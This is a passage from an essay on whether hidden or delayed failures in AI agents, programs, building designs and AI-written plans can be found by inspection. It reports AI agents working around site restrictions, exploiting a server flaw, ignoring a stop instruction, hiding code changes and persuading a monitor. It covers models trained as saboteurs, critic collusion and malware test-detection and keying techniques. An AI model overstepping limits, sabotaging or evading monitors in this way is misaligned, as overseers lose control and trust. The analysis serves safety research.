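An agent can also try another approach when someone blocks its first one. Mythos 5 tried one approach after another, taking hundreds of actions to get the account it needed. Anthropic's October 2026 report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, describes a milder form of this on live websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that most of the behaviour was what the company calls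 persistence, where Claude worked around a restriction when it couldn't finish a task as given. For example, when a university's analysis tool returned an error, one model found a flaw in the university's server and used it to finish the calculation. Other models reached public data without paying the fee.

Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* reports that Anthropic judged these cases to have had "minimal real-world impact". Not all of them involved persistence. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form after being told to stop before submitting it, apparently because it expected one more confirmation page. Training may have encouraged some of the workarounds, since The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic is now removing or repairing training tasks that reward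 them.

A blocked program fails predictably. If a mechanical stop keeps the water company's gate from opening more than halfway, the program in version A will hit that stop every time. An agent trying to lower the water might instead ask an operator to remove the stop, and give a good reason.

An agent can find out what worries a particular inspector and address that, whereas a program's false comments or documentation are the same for every reader. In a set of simulated case studies from summer 2026, Anthropic describes agents that hid a code change, mislabelled transcripts and coached a person's stand-in. The inspector may also be an AI, and equally open to persuasion. A new monitor that Anthropic ran on the records of the cybersecurity incidents missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning convinced it that the environment was simulated. Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight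 in any of the incidents, so a model can apparently persuade a monitor without trying to.

### A disposition with no plan behind it

An agent may also have nothing to hide at inspection time, only a disposition that will lead to harm in the right circumstances. Suppose the gate agent has a strong tendency to finish whatever it has started. During a storm in 2031, it begins a large release of water, and then messages arrive about campers on the riverbank. The agent has taken part in many drills, so it decides that this is another one and keeps the gate open. An inspector who searched the agent in 2027 for a plan to flood the valley would not have found one, because it had no such plan.

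The Mythos 5 incident looks much like this. Investigators showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident separately, and the copies read 79% of the pieces as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly read the evidence that way in only about 1% of its actions. When investigators questioned it at successive points in the record, its acknowledgement of possible harm peaked at about 88% soon after it decided to upload the package. It fell to about 15% within the next 200 actions and was near zero by the time it uploaded the package.

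Anthropic suspects that momentum played a part. A reminder to leave outside systems alone made the model stop 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model read, and 40% of the time when three of the model's own turns followed it. Audits before release hadn't warned the company of misalignment this severe.

The failure was still present at inspection, in the weakest of the three senses described earlier, but the inspector would have had to find the tendency and then imagine what kind of situation would trigger it.

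### What an inspector can do with an agent

An inspector also has options with an agent that don't exist with a program, such as asking it what it is doing. Investigators at Anthropic did this by cutting a transcript short and adding a question, as if someone had interrupted the run. This was useful, but the answers changed with the wording and often differed between vague and pointed questions.

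The inspector can also keep watching after the tests end. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that it had paused internal use of a long-running model after incidents that its earlier tests had missed. It then rebuilt its monitoring to check whole sequences of actions and where they were heading, as well as whether each action was allowed. The same approach would suit the gate agent, which could do a lot of damage through fifty small gate openings that each look reasonable.

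If an agent misbehaves, its developer can try to correct it by further training, but can't read the resulting change the way an engineer can read a repair to a program. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes how the company and Apollo Research, an AI testing organisation, trained two models to reason about rules against scheming before they act. Covert actions, such as withholding relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4% in one model and from 8.7% to 0.3% in the other. OpenAI cautions that the models may also have become better at recognising tests, which could account for part of the drop.

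An inspector can make an agent most like a finished artifact by copying it and rerunning it from a saved state. A language model's next output depends on its weights, the text in front of it and the random numbers used to choose among likely words. An inspector who saves the weights and the text can restart the model from the same point a thousand times, with no memory carried from one run to the next. During the test, the agent is a fixed function apart from its random choices. The cross-examination of debaters used the same method. The inspector also has to restore any notes or files the agent keeps, and to simulate the outside world, because some real actions, such as releasing water from a reservoir, can't be reversed.

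Rerunning an agent can show that a single run was misleading. In another of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model broke into outside systems but stopped as soon as it realised they were real. In most of the reruns, it carried on attacking. If an agent misbehaves in 2% of runs from a given state, 150 reruns have about a 95% chance of showing the misbehaviour at least once.

Inspectors can also change one piece of evidence at a time and see what the agent does. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to the upload, stronger signs that the internet was real raised the share of reruns in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of reruns either way. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the live internet completely stopped the original route, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of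 reruns. An inspector who only read the model's stated beliefs would have been much more reassured than one who reran it.

Testing a restored copy of an agent in faked surroundings is like setting a program's clock forward to look for a date trigger. The program will accept the false date unless its author gave it a way to check, but an agent can examine its surroundings and conclude that the inspector has faked them. Restarting the agent prevents it from learning across tests, but it can still recognise the test it is in.

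### An audit of models trained to sabotage

The most direct test of these methods is a blind audit that Anthropic ran on its own models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's internal work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. They added two benign versions and asked a human auditor to identify the saboteurs.

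An automated agent tested the five models in simulated situations, producing about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. The auditor then had two hours to review the results. He estimated the probability that each model would try to harm the company, and his estimates were above 97% for every saboteur and below 50% for every benign model, so he sorted all five correctly.

On its own, the automated agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It nearly always flagged the incriminating transcripts of the other two, but lost them among thousands of others when it wrote its overall summaries, and average scores didn't separate these two from the benign models. The auditor found both by reading the transcripts with the worst scores. This was harder than usual because the benign models were more erratic than the models Anthropic releases. But the saboteurs sometimes misbehaved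 in coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to catch them.

All three saboteurs were "overt", meaning that the researchers hadn't trained them to hide their actions from an audit. In one transcript, a saboteur considered an unauthorised order to release a model outside the company. It reasoned that if the order was a test, refusing would win it trust and more freedom for sabotage later. It correctly refused, but it had written its hidden goal where the auditor could read it.

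A saboteur would be harder to catch if it kept such thoughts out of its written reasoning, behaved well whenever it recognised an audit, or sabotaged in ways that looked like honest mistakes. Treutlein and colleagues leave all three cases for future work. To detect sabotage that looks like honest mistakes, an auditor would probably have to compare average performance over many tasks, since no single transcript would be strong evidence of it. The team hasn't seen its automated agents do this well.

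## Must a delayed failure in a readable program or design be visible?

The claim that a delayed failure can be found in the artifact should be strongest for programs and designs short and clear enough to read. Any trick that hides a failure in readable text will probably also work in larger or less clear artifacts.

### What reading found in engines and trains

Regulators test a new car's exhaust in a laboratory, on rollers, while a driver follows a published speed profile. Volkswagen's diesel software could detect this test. On the road it cut back some of the emission controls, and some cars then emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Almost any real journey would trigger this hidden failure, but no number of standard laboratory tests would. Road measurements eventually raised suspicion by showing that emissions were too high, but they did not reveal the cause.

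In *How They Did It* (2017), Contag, Li and colleagues explain what the software was doing. They worked from the machine code in the engine's control unit, which Bosch makes, and from Bosch's block diagrams of that code, which car tuners trade online. The diagrams include a signal with the innocent name "customer-specific acoustic condition". It works roughly as follows:

1. When the engine starts, the software assumes that a test is under way if the temperatures and air pressure are within broad limits, which most ordinary drives also meet.
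2. It then tracks time and distance. For each official test it stores two curves, which give the least and the greatest distance that a car following the test could have covered by each moment.
3. If the car's distance leaves the band between the two curves, the software rules out that test for the rest of the drive.
4. Once it has ruled out every test, it switches to its road settings.

The number of bands grew from none in 2006 to seven in 2009, and later to ten. In December 2014, when California's regulator was already investigating, a few versions gained another check. It ruled out some of the tests if the steering wheel stayed more than 20 degrees off centre for about a second, because a car on rollers doesn't need to be steered.

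Contag and colleagues then wrote a tool, CurveDiff, to look for the same logic in other versions of the software. It traces where each value in the machine code comes from, without relying on names, and finds every place where the program reads a number off a stored curve. It then picks out pairs of readings that use the same time but different curves, and whose results the program compares with a single distance. Finally, it extracts the two curves and checks which official tests fit between them.

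The team ran CurveDiff on 963 versions of the software. It completed the analysis of 924, typically in under two minutes each, and found the test detection in 406 of those (44%). In 333 of the 406, at least one band was active. In the other 73, the carmaker had disabled the detection code by storing curves that no drive could match. An inspector who read the code but not the stored numbers would have had trouble telling the two groups apart.

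CurveDiff finds copies of a trick that its makers already understood. It would miss the timer-based trick they found by hand in the Fiat 500X. From 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started, about as long as a standard test lasts, the software cleaned out the car's nitrogen-oxide trap less often. Finding Volkswagen's logic in the first place also took some persistence, since the diagram in one Bosch document is on page 3,102 of 8,771.

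The Polish operator Lower Silesian Railways had a similar problem with its 11 Impuls trains, which Newag had built and an independent workshop called SPS maintained. After servicing, several would not start. BadCyber's *Dieselgate, but for trains* reports that Newag blamed a "safety system", but the 20,000 pages of instructions didn't mention one. With six trains out of action and penalties of over $1,000 a day for each train stuck in the workshop, SPS searched online for "Polish hackers" and hired three members of Dragon Sector, a hacking group.

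The three hackers needed two months to analyse the software, according to INCIBE's *Polish hackers repair trains deliberately blocked by manufacturer*. The security firm Kaspersky says they compared the software of disabled trains with that of working ones. One train's computer contained the coordinates of rival workshops and locked the train if it spent more than ten days at one of them. Other versions locked a train after a certain date, or after it had stood idle for a set time.

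A condition in the code can be easy to see while people still dispute who put it there and why. 404 Media's *Polish hackers repaired trains the manufacturer artificially bricked* reports that Newag denied disabling the trains and demanded that the railway withdraw the repaired ones as unsafe. Newag also sued the researchers. In May 2025, one of the three was still giving updates on the legal proceedings in a talk, *Locks in Newag trains* (Kowalczyk, 2025).

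People may also read a condition without understanding it. Someone uploaded Fast16, sabotage software from 2005, to a public malware library in 2017, and a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne noticed it in 2019. He and a colleague tried for years to work out what it did and succeeded only after they turned to AI, according to Zetter Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2026). They found that it corrupted high-precision calculations but couldn't say which ones.

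A delayed failure can go unrecognized even when its trigger is readable in the code. Symantec's *Fast16* (2026) describes code that interferes with two engineering programs, but only when they simulate high explosives. In most variants, it starts to falsify the pressure when the density of the simulated material passes 30 grams per cubic centimetre. To understand that threshold, a reader had to know that uranium, normally at about 19, gets that dense only when explosives compress it in a nuclear weapon.

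Reading the code worked in all three cases, but each time the readers had a reason to look. Volkswagen's cars polluted too much on the road, the trains had stopped, and a leaked American intelligence tool mentioned fast16 by name. The water company's engineers would have no such hint and no failed controller to compare with a working one.

### A condition that nobody can meet

Readers can find triggers that testers could not hit in practice. Suppose the gate program accepts a maintenance code and contains a 617-digit number N. The gate opens fully if the code divides N exactly and is neither 1 nor N. The author made N by multiplying two 309-digit primes, so exactly two codes work and the author knows both. Anyone else would have to factor N, and no publicly known method could do that on today's computers in a useful time. Guessing a billion codes a second for the age of the universe would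 almost certainly fail too.

An inspector with black-box access therefore can't tell this program from a sound one. Even without knowing the factors, an inspector who can read the text can see the line that tests the code and the next line, which opens the gate. The engineers can delete the branch, or remove the condition from a copy and run it to see what happens.

Newag's trains had a milder version of this. Kowalczyk's team found that a secret combination of buttons in the driver's cab unlocked a disabled train. The mechanics were unlikely to press it by chance, but anyone who read the software could find it.

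So the condition is visible in readable code even if nobody can meet it. This helps only under four assumptions, each of which can fail: the inspector can follow the code to its consequences, those consequences are in the text, the text matches the program that actually runs, and the fault is something present rather than something missing.

### No checker works for every program

The best-known obstacle to working out from code what a program will do is a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It covers any property that depends only on what a program does on each input, not on how its text looks. Rice's theorem states that if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single method can correctly determine for every possible program whether it has the property.

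The proof turns a perfect checker into something impossible. Suppose a checker could take any program and say whether it will ever open the gate fully. Pick some other program Q, which has nothing to do with gates, and write a new gate program:

1. Keep the gate shut and run Q, ignoring its output.
2. If Q finishes, open the gate fully.

This program opens the gate if and only if Q finishes. We could therefore use the checker to determine, for any program, whether it finishes or runs for ever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no method can do this. If one existed, we could write a program D that reads another program's text and uses the method to determine whether that program would finish when given its own text. D then runs for ever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. When we give D its own text, it finishes if and only if it doesn't finish, which is a contradiction.

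The same construction works for other properties if we replace the second step with any program that has the property. (If a program that runs forever and does nothing already has it, the proof uses the opposite property.) Rice's theorem rules out a perfect detector of hidden failures for all programs. In *Use of Cryptography in Malware Obfuscation*, Asghar, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) accept that antivirus software has the same limit: no detector can avoid both false alarms and misses on every possible collection of programs.

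The theorem is a weak obstacle for the water company, though. It rules out a single method that works for every program, but it doesn't imply that any particular program can't be analyzed. An engineer can often see what a twenty-line program with no loops will do.

The theorem also assumes unlimited memory, but a controller with n bits of memory has at most 2^n states, so a checker could in principle go through them all. This is easy with 20 bits, which give about a million states, but 300 bits give more states than there are atoms in the visible universe, so the checker needs methods that handle many states at once. The question can therefore be answered in principle, but finding the answer may take too long. The checker that Dantas and colleagues built, for example, ran out of time on nonlinear arithmetic.

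A checker can also be right every time if it may sometimes answer "can't tell". The company can then refuse any program that gets this answer. It will reject some sound programs, and their authors will have to rewrite them in a form the checker can analyze or supply a machine-checked proof. This is reasonable to ask of an AI author, which can rewrite a program with little effort.

The company can also restrict the language. A simple search can settle whether a program contains an instruction to read the clock, because this is a fact about the program's text and Rice's theorem doesn't apply. Banning the clock isn't quite enough to prevent time-delayed failures, because a program can count its own cycles. A controller that runs its program 100 times a second needs only 34 bits of memory to count past four years. The engineers would also have to check what every counter is for.

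### Payloads that only the target can unlock

A program can carry part of its code in encrypted form, so that nobody can read the harmful instructions without the key. Whether this hides them depends on where the key is. Most malware that uses encryption contains both the key and the decryption routine, as Asghar and colleagues point out, so a patient reader can decrypt it.

They also prove that encryption doesn't always hide a harmful program. If the encrypted program gives the same output as the original on every input, a detector can recognise it by its outputs, provided that a manageable number of inputs is enough to tell the known harmful programs from the harmless ones. To evade such a detector, the program has to behave differently on the inspector's machine and on the target.

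*Environmental keying* does this. MITRE ATT&CK's *Execution Guardrails*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, defines it as deriving the decryption key from conditions that the attacker expects to find only on the target. The attacker encrypts the payload with this key but leaves the key out of the program. The program contains only a *hash* of the key, a fingerprint that is easy to compute from the key but practically impossible to reverse. On every machine it reaches, the program derives a candidate key from the same kinds of conditions and compares its hash with the stored one. It decrypts and runs the payload if the hashes match, and otherwise does nothing.

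Gauss, a spying program that Kaspersky discovered in 2012, is the famous example. One of its modules spreads on USB sticks and carries an encrypted payload. Securelist's *The Mystery of the Encrypted Gauss Payload* (2012) gives the whole procedure:

1. Gauss lists the folders in which the machine looks for programs. It adds the names in the main program folder that begin with a character beyond "z" in the standard ordering, such as "~" or an Arabic or Hebrew letter.
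2. It forms every possible pair of entries from this list and adds 16 fixed bytes to each.
3. It applies a hash function called MD5 to the result, and then applies it another 10,000 times.
4. If the outcome equals a number stored in the program, Gauss has found the right pair. It repeats the hashing with a different set of fixed bytes to get the decryption key.

Because the last step uses different bytes, the stored number doesn't reveal the key. Dark Reading's *Crypto Experts Called On To Crack Cyberspy Tool's Encryption* (2012) reports that the key is 128 bits long, which is far too long to guess directly. Kaspersky's researchers tried millions of pairs of known names without success, then published the data and asked cryptographers worldwide for help. The payload is large enough to hold code for attacking industrial equipment, but nobody knows whether it does. Asghar and colleagues still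 described the payload as undecrypted ten years later, and nobody appears to have announced a solution since.

The payload is protected because the folder name is hard to guess. Suppose the name has eight Arabic letters and the inspector already knows the other half of the pair. A computer that calculates 100 billion MD5 hashes a second could try about 10 million names a second, and would try them all in about ten hours. With twelve letters, it would need over 700 years.

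Asghar and colleagues score a detector by adding its rate of false alarms to its rate of misses. A detector that ignores the program and guesses has a total of exactly 1, and any useful detector has a total below 1. If matching machines are so rare that the detector can't expect to find one in a feasible number of tries, its total rises to 1 on the encrypted programs, however low it was before encryption. The encryption gives no protection if matching machines are common enough to find.

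A date alone is a poor key, because an inspector can try every minute of the next twenty years in seconds. Ebowla, an environmental keying toolkit presented at security conferences, lets an author include the date in the key. But an author who wants to hide what will happen on 1 March 2031 has to derive the key from something harder to guess, such as a name or a serial number at the target site.

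A small design choice can also expose a hidden payload. Ebowla stores a hash of the payload instead of a hash of the key, so an inspector who keeps hashes of known harmful code can recognise the payload without decrypting it.

An author could avoid guessable facts by choosing the key at random. Asghar and colleagues prove that the payload is then safe from any feasible detector, but they dismiss the scheme as useless because the program can't find the key either. That objection doesn't apply to an author who can send the key later, for example as a maintenance code. The gate program would then contain an encrypted block and a line that decrypts and runs it when the right code arrives.

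Even then, the inspector can see that the program contains an unreadable block that it might run. Antivirus firms can't reject all such programs, because honest companies also encrypt code to protect their intellectual property, and the false alarms would be unacceptable. But the water company is buying one program for one gate, so it can make readable code a condition of the purchase.

### Clean source, altered program

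Engineers usually read *source code*, the text that a programmer writes, but a machine runs the binary code that a *compiler* makes from it. If the compiler adds harmful code, the source won't show it. Ken Thompson described how to build such a compiler in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*.

Suppose Thompson changes the compiler's source so that whenever it compiles the Unix login program, it inserts code that accepts a password of his choice. Anyone who reads the compiler's source will see this, so he adds a second change: whenever the compiler compiles a compiler, it inserts both changes into the new one. He compiles this version once, installs the resulting binary, and then deletes both changes from the source.

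From then on, the source code of both the login program and the compiler is clean. But the installed compiler puts the backdoor into every new login program, and both tricks into every new compiler built with it. Reading the source code, however carefully, will never reveal the backdoor.

The water company would be exposed to the same attack through the software that translates its gate program for the controller. The failure would be in the binary rather than in the program the engineers inspect. Someone who read the binary could find it, as Contag and colleagues did with Volkswagen's engine software. But reading a binary takes much longer, and the tools for doing so are also compiled programs, so they could be compromised in the same way.

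Similar attacks have happened. Fast16 changes the simulation programs as the computer loads them from disk, so an engineer with a perfect copy of the original program could still have received false results. The attacker who planted a backdoor in the xz compression library in 2024 put part of it in the release files but left that part out of the public source repository, where most people would have looked.

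David A. Wheeler worked out a practical defence, *diverse double-compiling*, in a 2005 paper and a 2009 doctoral dissertation. It uses a second compiler, T, from an independent source to check the suspect compiler, A. We have A's source code, and A's makers say they built A by compiling that source with A itself.

1. Compile A's source with T. The result, X, should do the same job as A, although its binary looks different because T translates in its own style.
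2. Compile A's source again, this time with X. Call the result Y.
3. Compare Y with A, bit by bit.

If A is a faithful translation of its source, it behaves the same way as X, which is translated from the same source. Given the same text to compile, the two must produce the same binary, so Y will be identical to A. If A contains Thompson's trick, X does not, because T does not insert it. The trick is then missing from Y too, so Y differs from A.

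The second compiler can be slow or even faulty, as long as its faults don't affect this one job and it doesn't contain the same trick. Wheeler applied the method successfully to the widely used C compiler GCC, and also used it to expose a small Lisp compiler that had been built to contain such an attack. The compilers have to produce exactly the same output each time, so even a time stamp in the binary can cause a false alarm. A match shows only that the binary corresponds to its source, so someone still has to read the source.

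Independence could be harder to ensure once AI systems write compilers, because the same model could write compilers for two rival companies and put the same trick in each. It would be better to use an old compiler from before such models existed, even a clumsy one.

### A load that nobody calculated

Engineers may read a complete and honest design and still miss a failure because the problem is something the design leaves out. The classic case is the Citicorp tower in New York, a 59-storey skyscraper that opened in 1977. A church occupied one corner of the site, so the structural engineer, William LeMessurier, put the tower's four outer columns at the midpoints of its sides instead of at its corners. Diagonal steel braces carry the loads down to these columns.

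The city's building code required engineers to calculate the effect of wind blowing squarely against a face of the tower. In 1978, after a question from a student, LeMessurier calculated the effect of wind blowing diagonally against a corner and pushing on two faces at once. By his calculation, this increased the force in some braces by 40%. Joe Morgenstern told the story in *The Fifty-Nine-Story Crisis*, a 1995 article in the New Yorker.

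The braces could take that, but their joints might not. LeMessurier had recently learned that the builders had bolted the joints instead of welding them, to save money. A joint only has to hold the difference between the wind pulling it apart and the weight of the building pressing it together, so a modest increase in the wind's pull can greatly increase the load on the bolts. If the wind pulls with a force of 100 and the weight presses with 75, the bolts have to hold 25. If the pull rises to 140, they have to hold 65, which is the 160% increase LeMessurier found.

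He estimated that if a power cut disabled the device that damped the tower's swaying, a storm strong enough to break the weakest joint would come about once every 16 years. That autumn, welders worked at night to attach steel plates over the joints, and the public didn't learn why until Morgenstern's article.

Nothing was hidden in the drawings, which showed the positions of the columns, braces and bolts. Anyone could have checked that they complied with the building code. To find the problem, someone had to think of a wind that neither the drawings nor the code mentioned, and then calculate its effect. The program that Kim and colleagues describe has the same kind of flaw, since it raises a lift without checking that the gripper has closed.

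An inspector can look for omissions by working from a list of circumstances instead of from the text, asking what the program would do in each one. For the gate, the list might include ice, a stuck sensor, a power cut in the middle of a release, and two operators giving opposite orders. The list can only include circumstances that somebody has thought of, so it helps to have several people write it, including some who know little about how engineers normally do the job. For example, a student's question led to the recalculation of the Citicorp tower.

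Even a complete design and a definite question may not be enough to establish whether the failure is there. In 2019, Park, Duthinh and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology re-examined the problem with wind-tunnel data and modern methods in *Wind Effects on a Tall Building with Square Cross-Section and Mid-Side Base Columns*. They concluded that diagonal winds had not been the threat LeMessurier believed, so the tower may not have needed the repair. By then, engineers had known the tower's geometry, its bolts and the disputed wind for more than forty years.

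## Can people find the flaw in a plan before they carry it out?

A program runs by itself, but people have to carry out a plan, so they can read it, argue about it and stop halfway. An AI might write a plan for building a water-treatment plant and hand it over as an ordinary document. The plan isn't compiled, so a compiler can't add anything to it afterwards. Engineers can still miss a problem that nobody has hidden, as they did with the design of the Citicorp tower. A very capable AI may also know much more than the people who have to approve its plan, which would make flaws harder to find.

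### The case for written plans

Eric Drexler has argued since his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* that very capable AI can take the form of many separate services instead of one agent with its own goals. The open agency he proposes depends on written plans. Other systems have to act on each plan, so it must use terms they can interpret. People can usually read it too, though Drexler adds that this comes "with caveats". If a plan is poorly explained, they can reject it and ask for another, which a generative model can easily produce.

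Drexler's later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* adds that the models that propose plans also criticise each other's plans, and people choose one with advice from AI systems that point out problems and trade-offs. Specialised systems then do the work as limited tasks, each with its own authority and resources, and the results are used to revise the plan. He points out that human institutions already work this way and have sent spacecraft to the Moon although nobody involved understood everything.

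The AI critics might collude with the AI planner. Drexler answers that collusion requires a shared improper goal, which is hard to maintain between systems with opposing roles, different training and limited communication. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic researchers in AI safety, doubts that this would hold for systems far more capable than people. He thinks a designer and a checker with different aims could still make a deal in which the checker approves a dangerous design and gets a share of what the designer gains.

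Critics can also miss the same flaw without colluding. Suppose each of five critics has a 40% chance of noticing a certain flaw. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one notices it is 92%. If all five are copies of one model and share the same gap in knowledge, the chance may be little better than 40%.

### Is the search itself dangerous?

In a September 2021 online debate, Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo discussed an AI that only writes plans for people to follow. Ngo was the more hopeful of the two. Yudkowsky asked why such an AI would be safer. If an AI designs a microscopic machine, he said, it makes no obvious difference whether the AI sends the DNA sequence straight to a laboratory or a person reads the sequence and retypes it into an email.

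Yudkowsky argued that "it is the search itself that is dangerous" when the search is strong enough. He illustrated this with a malfunctioning time machine that has no mind and produces whatever output will lead to the most paperclips. Its output could still kill people if killing them led to more paperclips.

A search can also favour hidden flaws when the AI running it intends no harm and doesn't even know about the flaws. Suppose an AI considers 10,000 plans for a plant and recommends the cheapest one that the reviewers would approve. Ten of the plans leave out a protection, which makes them cheaper than all the others, and the reviewers won't notice that it's missing. A plan picked at random would have a one in 1,000 chance of containing the flaw, but the recommended plan is certain to contain it.

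Ngo replied that making plans is different from pursuing goals. A planner could describe how to get from any situation, even an imaginary one, to any goal, without having goals of its own in the real world. Yudkowsky accepted that such a planner makes sense and might be noticeably less dangerous. But he said that anyone could make it dangerous by giving it the real situation as input, and that a plan that would harm its readers in the imaginary situation might also harm them in the real one.

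Ngo then asked whether training could produce a planner that spends 99% of its effort on the task and 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan, perhaps by letting it output only a short outline. Yudkowsky said the 1% would be lethal in a system able to design such machines. He also thought a short outline would give little protection, because the danger depends on how hard the plan was to devise. A program that prints "go save the world" is safe but useless. An outline that people could not have devised themselves still depends on a lot of reasoning they haven't seen.

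They agreed on more than this exchange suggests. Yudkowsky accepted that AI systems already outperform people at many tasks without being able to search widely enough to threaten anyone. He also said that if a machine-checkable proof of some theorem were enough to save the world, he would immediately make that the main line of research. AI systems can now produce such proofs of major theorems, and a reader has to trust only the statement of the theorem and a small checking program. No such program can check a plan for a water-treatment plant, because much depends on the ground, the weather and the people who will run the plant.

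The argument about search combines two dangers. The first is that an AI might do harm while it is still working on the plan, for example by breaking into other computers to get more processing power. This is a problem with an agent, and inspecting the finished plan cannot prevent it. The second is that the plan itself might be dangerous, and whether people avoid that danger depends on how well they can check a plan they could not have written.

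### Is checking a plan easier than devising it?

Yudkowsky thinks people can't reliably check an AI's plan if they couldn't have devised it themselves, because the AI must have used facts about the world that they don't know. They would need those facts to foresee the plan's results. For example, someone from the thirteenth century could study an accurate drawing of an air conditioner and still not know why the air comes out cold.

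Paul Christiano, who worked on the OpenAI debate experiments described earlier, thinks this is probably wrong, because checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field of research. A mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with one, and engineers can test a new chip that they couldn't have built. Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, adds in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that AI critics make checking even easier. People are bad at finding bugs in code, but if a model identifies the input that causes trouble and the line that goes wrong, a programmer can tell fairly easily whether the bug is real.

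The alignment researcher John Wentworth disagrees strongly with Christiano. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he cites the things in his own house as evidence. He believes that if he researched almost any of them in depth, from his keyboard to his refrigerator, he would find faults that make his life worse and that would have been worth paying to avoid. He didn't notice these faults when he bought the products because he didn't know what to look for, so the makers had little reason to fix them. One of his examples is the single-hose portable air conditioner. The buyer feels cold air at the front, but the machine also blows room air out through the hose, and warm air leaks in to replace it.

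Readers of the essay raised some good objections. One pointed out that a shopper has little time for each purchase and can do well without finding the best possible product. Another noted that reviewers can always reject what they don't understand, so the real risk comes from flaws in things they wrongly think they understand. This reader expects such flaws to be rare if the reviewer is good.

The same discussion gives an example of how hard checking can be. A hundred people each make one part of an expensive product that works only if every part is right, and the company can't afford many full trials. Even after the product fails, someone who made one part can't tell whether that part was to blame without a large and expensive investigation.

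Checking gets harder when the author wants to deceive, because such an author can search for mistakes that experts are likely to miss. Even honest mistakes can survive expert review for years. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and nobody exposed the error until 1890. Christiano replies that it's also easier to recognise a sound argument against a fake chip than to design a fake that fools experts, which is probably true, but somebody has to find the argument first.

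Checking a plan can be much easier than devising it and still be too hard. If a plan represents 100,000 days of expert work and checking it takes 1% as long, the reviewers still need 1,000 days. Christiano's examples are also mostly cases where people know what a good result looks like and can test for it, while in Wentworth's examples people don't know which question to ask.

### A danger that nobody asked about

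Wentworth had already described such a case in *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* (2020). Someone asks a future language model to design a fusion generator that is cheap and simple enough to build in a garage. The design works as promised. Its builder shares the plans online, and soon people everywhere have clean, cheap power. But the design is also easy to turn into a bomb, which the model's answer would have revealed if anyone had asked.

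The physics is imaginary, and one reader objected that it is far from reality. The example is still useful because the design is dangerous even though the model doesn't lie, the plans are complete, and the generator would pass any test of how well it generates power. A reader can find the danger only by asking a question unrelated to the design's purpose, and by the time someone asks it, it's too late to withdraw the plans.

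Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that no tool is safe in every use. Wentworth replied that it matters who has to prevent the mistakes. Designers who build in a safeguard, as with table saws that stop when they touch skin, have to get it right only once, whereas every use is another chance to fail if safety depends on each user asking the right question. Shah saw the appeal of this but thought it too strong. He suspected that accident rates have been falling for centuries as people learned to handle dangerous technology, and thought this could continue with AI.

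The water company could ask a broader question, such as "What could go wrong if we build this?" This would probably work with the honest model in the scenario, and many current chatbots volunteer such warnings. Abram Demski, also an alignment researcher, suggested going further and making the system hold back until it believes that the user understands the consequences. But if the model answers that the design is safe and gives reasons, the user has to be able to judge them.

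### When nobody can locate the faulty step

An AI's argument can contain errors that even an honest expert can't find. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano call this the problem of *obfuscated arguments*. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but the argument is long, only a few of its steps are wrong, and neither debater knows which ones. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong, which sounds weak.

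Their simplest illustration uses a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test proves that the number isn't prime, without revealing its factors. The dishonest debater nevertheless argues that it is prime:

1. It has no prime factor smaller than X.
2. It has no prime factor larger than X, apart from possibly itself.

At least one of these claims must be false, but an honest debater who could always identify a false one could also factor the number. If the debaters split the claims into smaller and smaller ranges, nearly every range they check will really contain no factor. The dishonest debater can say that the honest proof also contains a mistake somewhere. The judge then sees two long arguments in which almost every step that anyone checks is right.

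Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge for long, because factoring is known to be hard. They worry more about a general recipe in which the debater chooses several claims, each probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The debater then argues that each claim is true and that it supports the answer. If the answer is wrong and the claims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is about one in a thousand. So the argument almost certainly contains a false claim, but the debater doesn't know which one is false.

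They found that they could build arguments like this for every physics question they had been studying. Honest arguments didn't look very different. Two honest examples already had about 30 steps each when they were less than half written out. Where the sides disagreed most, one thought a claim was about 100% likely to be true and the other thought it was 96% likely. To pick the right side, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step, which the researchers thought was probably unreasonable. Small doubts add up in a long argument. If 30 independent steps are each 99% likely to be right, there is a 74% chance that they are all right. If each is 96% likely, the chance falls to 29%.

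Cross-examination can force a dishonest debater to settle every detail of an argument, but even when the complete argument is written out, it may contain a false step that nobody can locate. The theoretical results about cross-examination avoided this problem by assuming debaters with unlimited computing power. With realistic debaters, Barnes and Christiano believe that the judge can trust roughly what lies in a smaller class called MA, where a polynomial-time verifier reads a proof of polynomial length and can use randomness. In practice, they would trust an argument only if it is short enough to check or if it would take many mistakes to make its conclusion wrong.

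This weakens Drexler's advice to reject badly explained plans. Experts are often right to be 90% confident of something even when they can't write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step, because they rely on experience and concepts the layperson lacks. A company that insists on full explanations will therefore reject some good plans. It may also accept a bad plan whose excellent explanation contains one false step.

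### A plant in twenty steps

Suppose the water company asks an AI for a plan to build a treatment plant, and receives twenty steps that any engineer can read. Two of them matter here:

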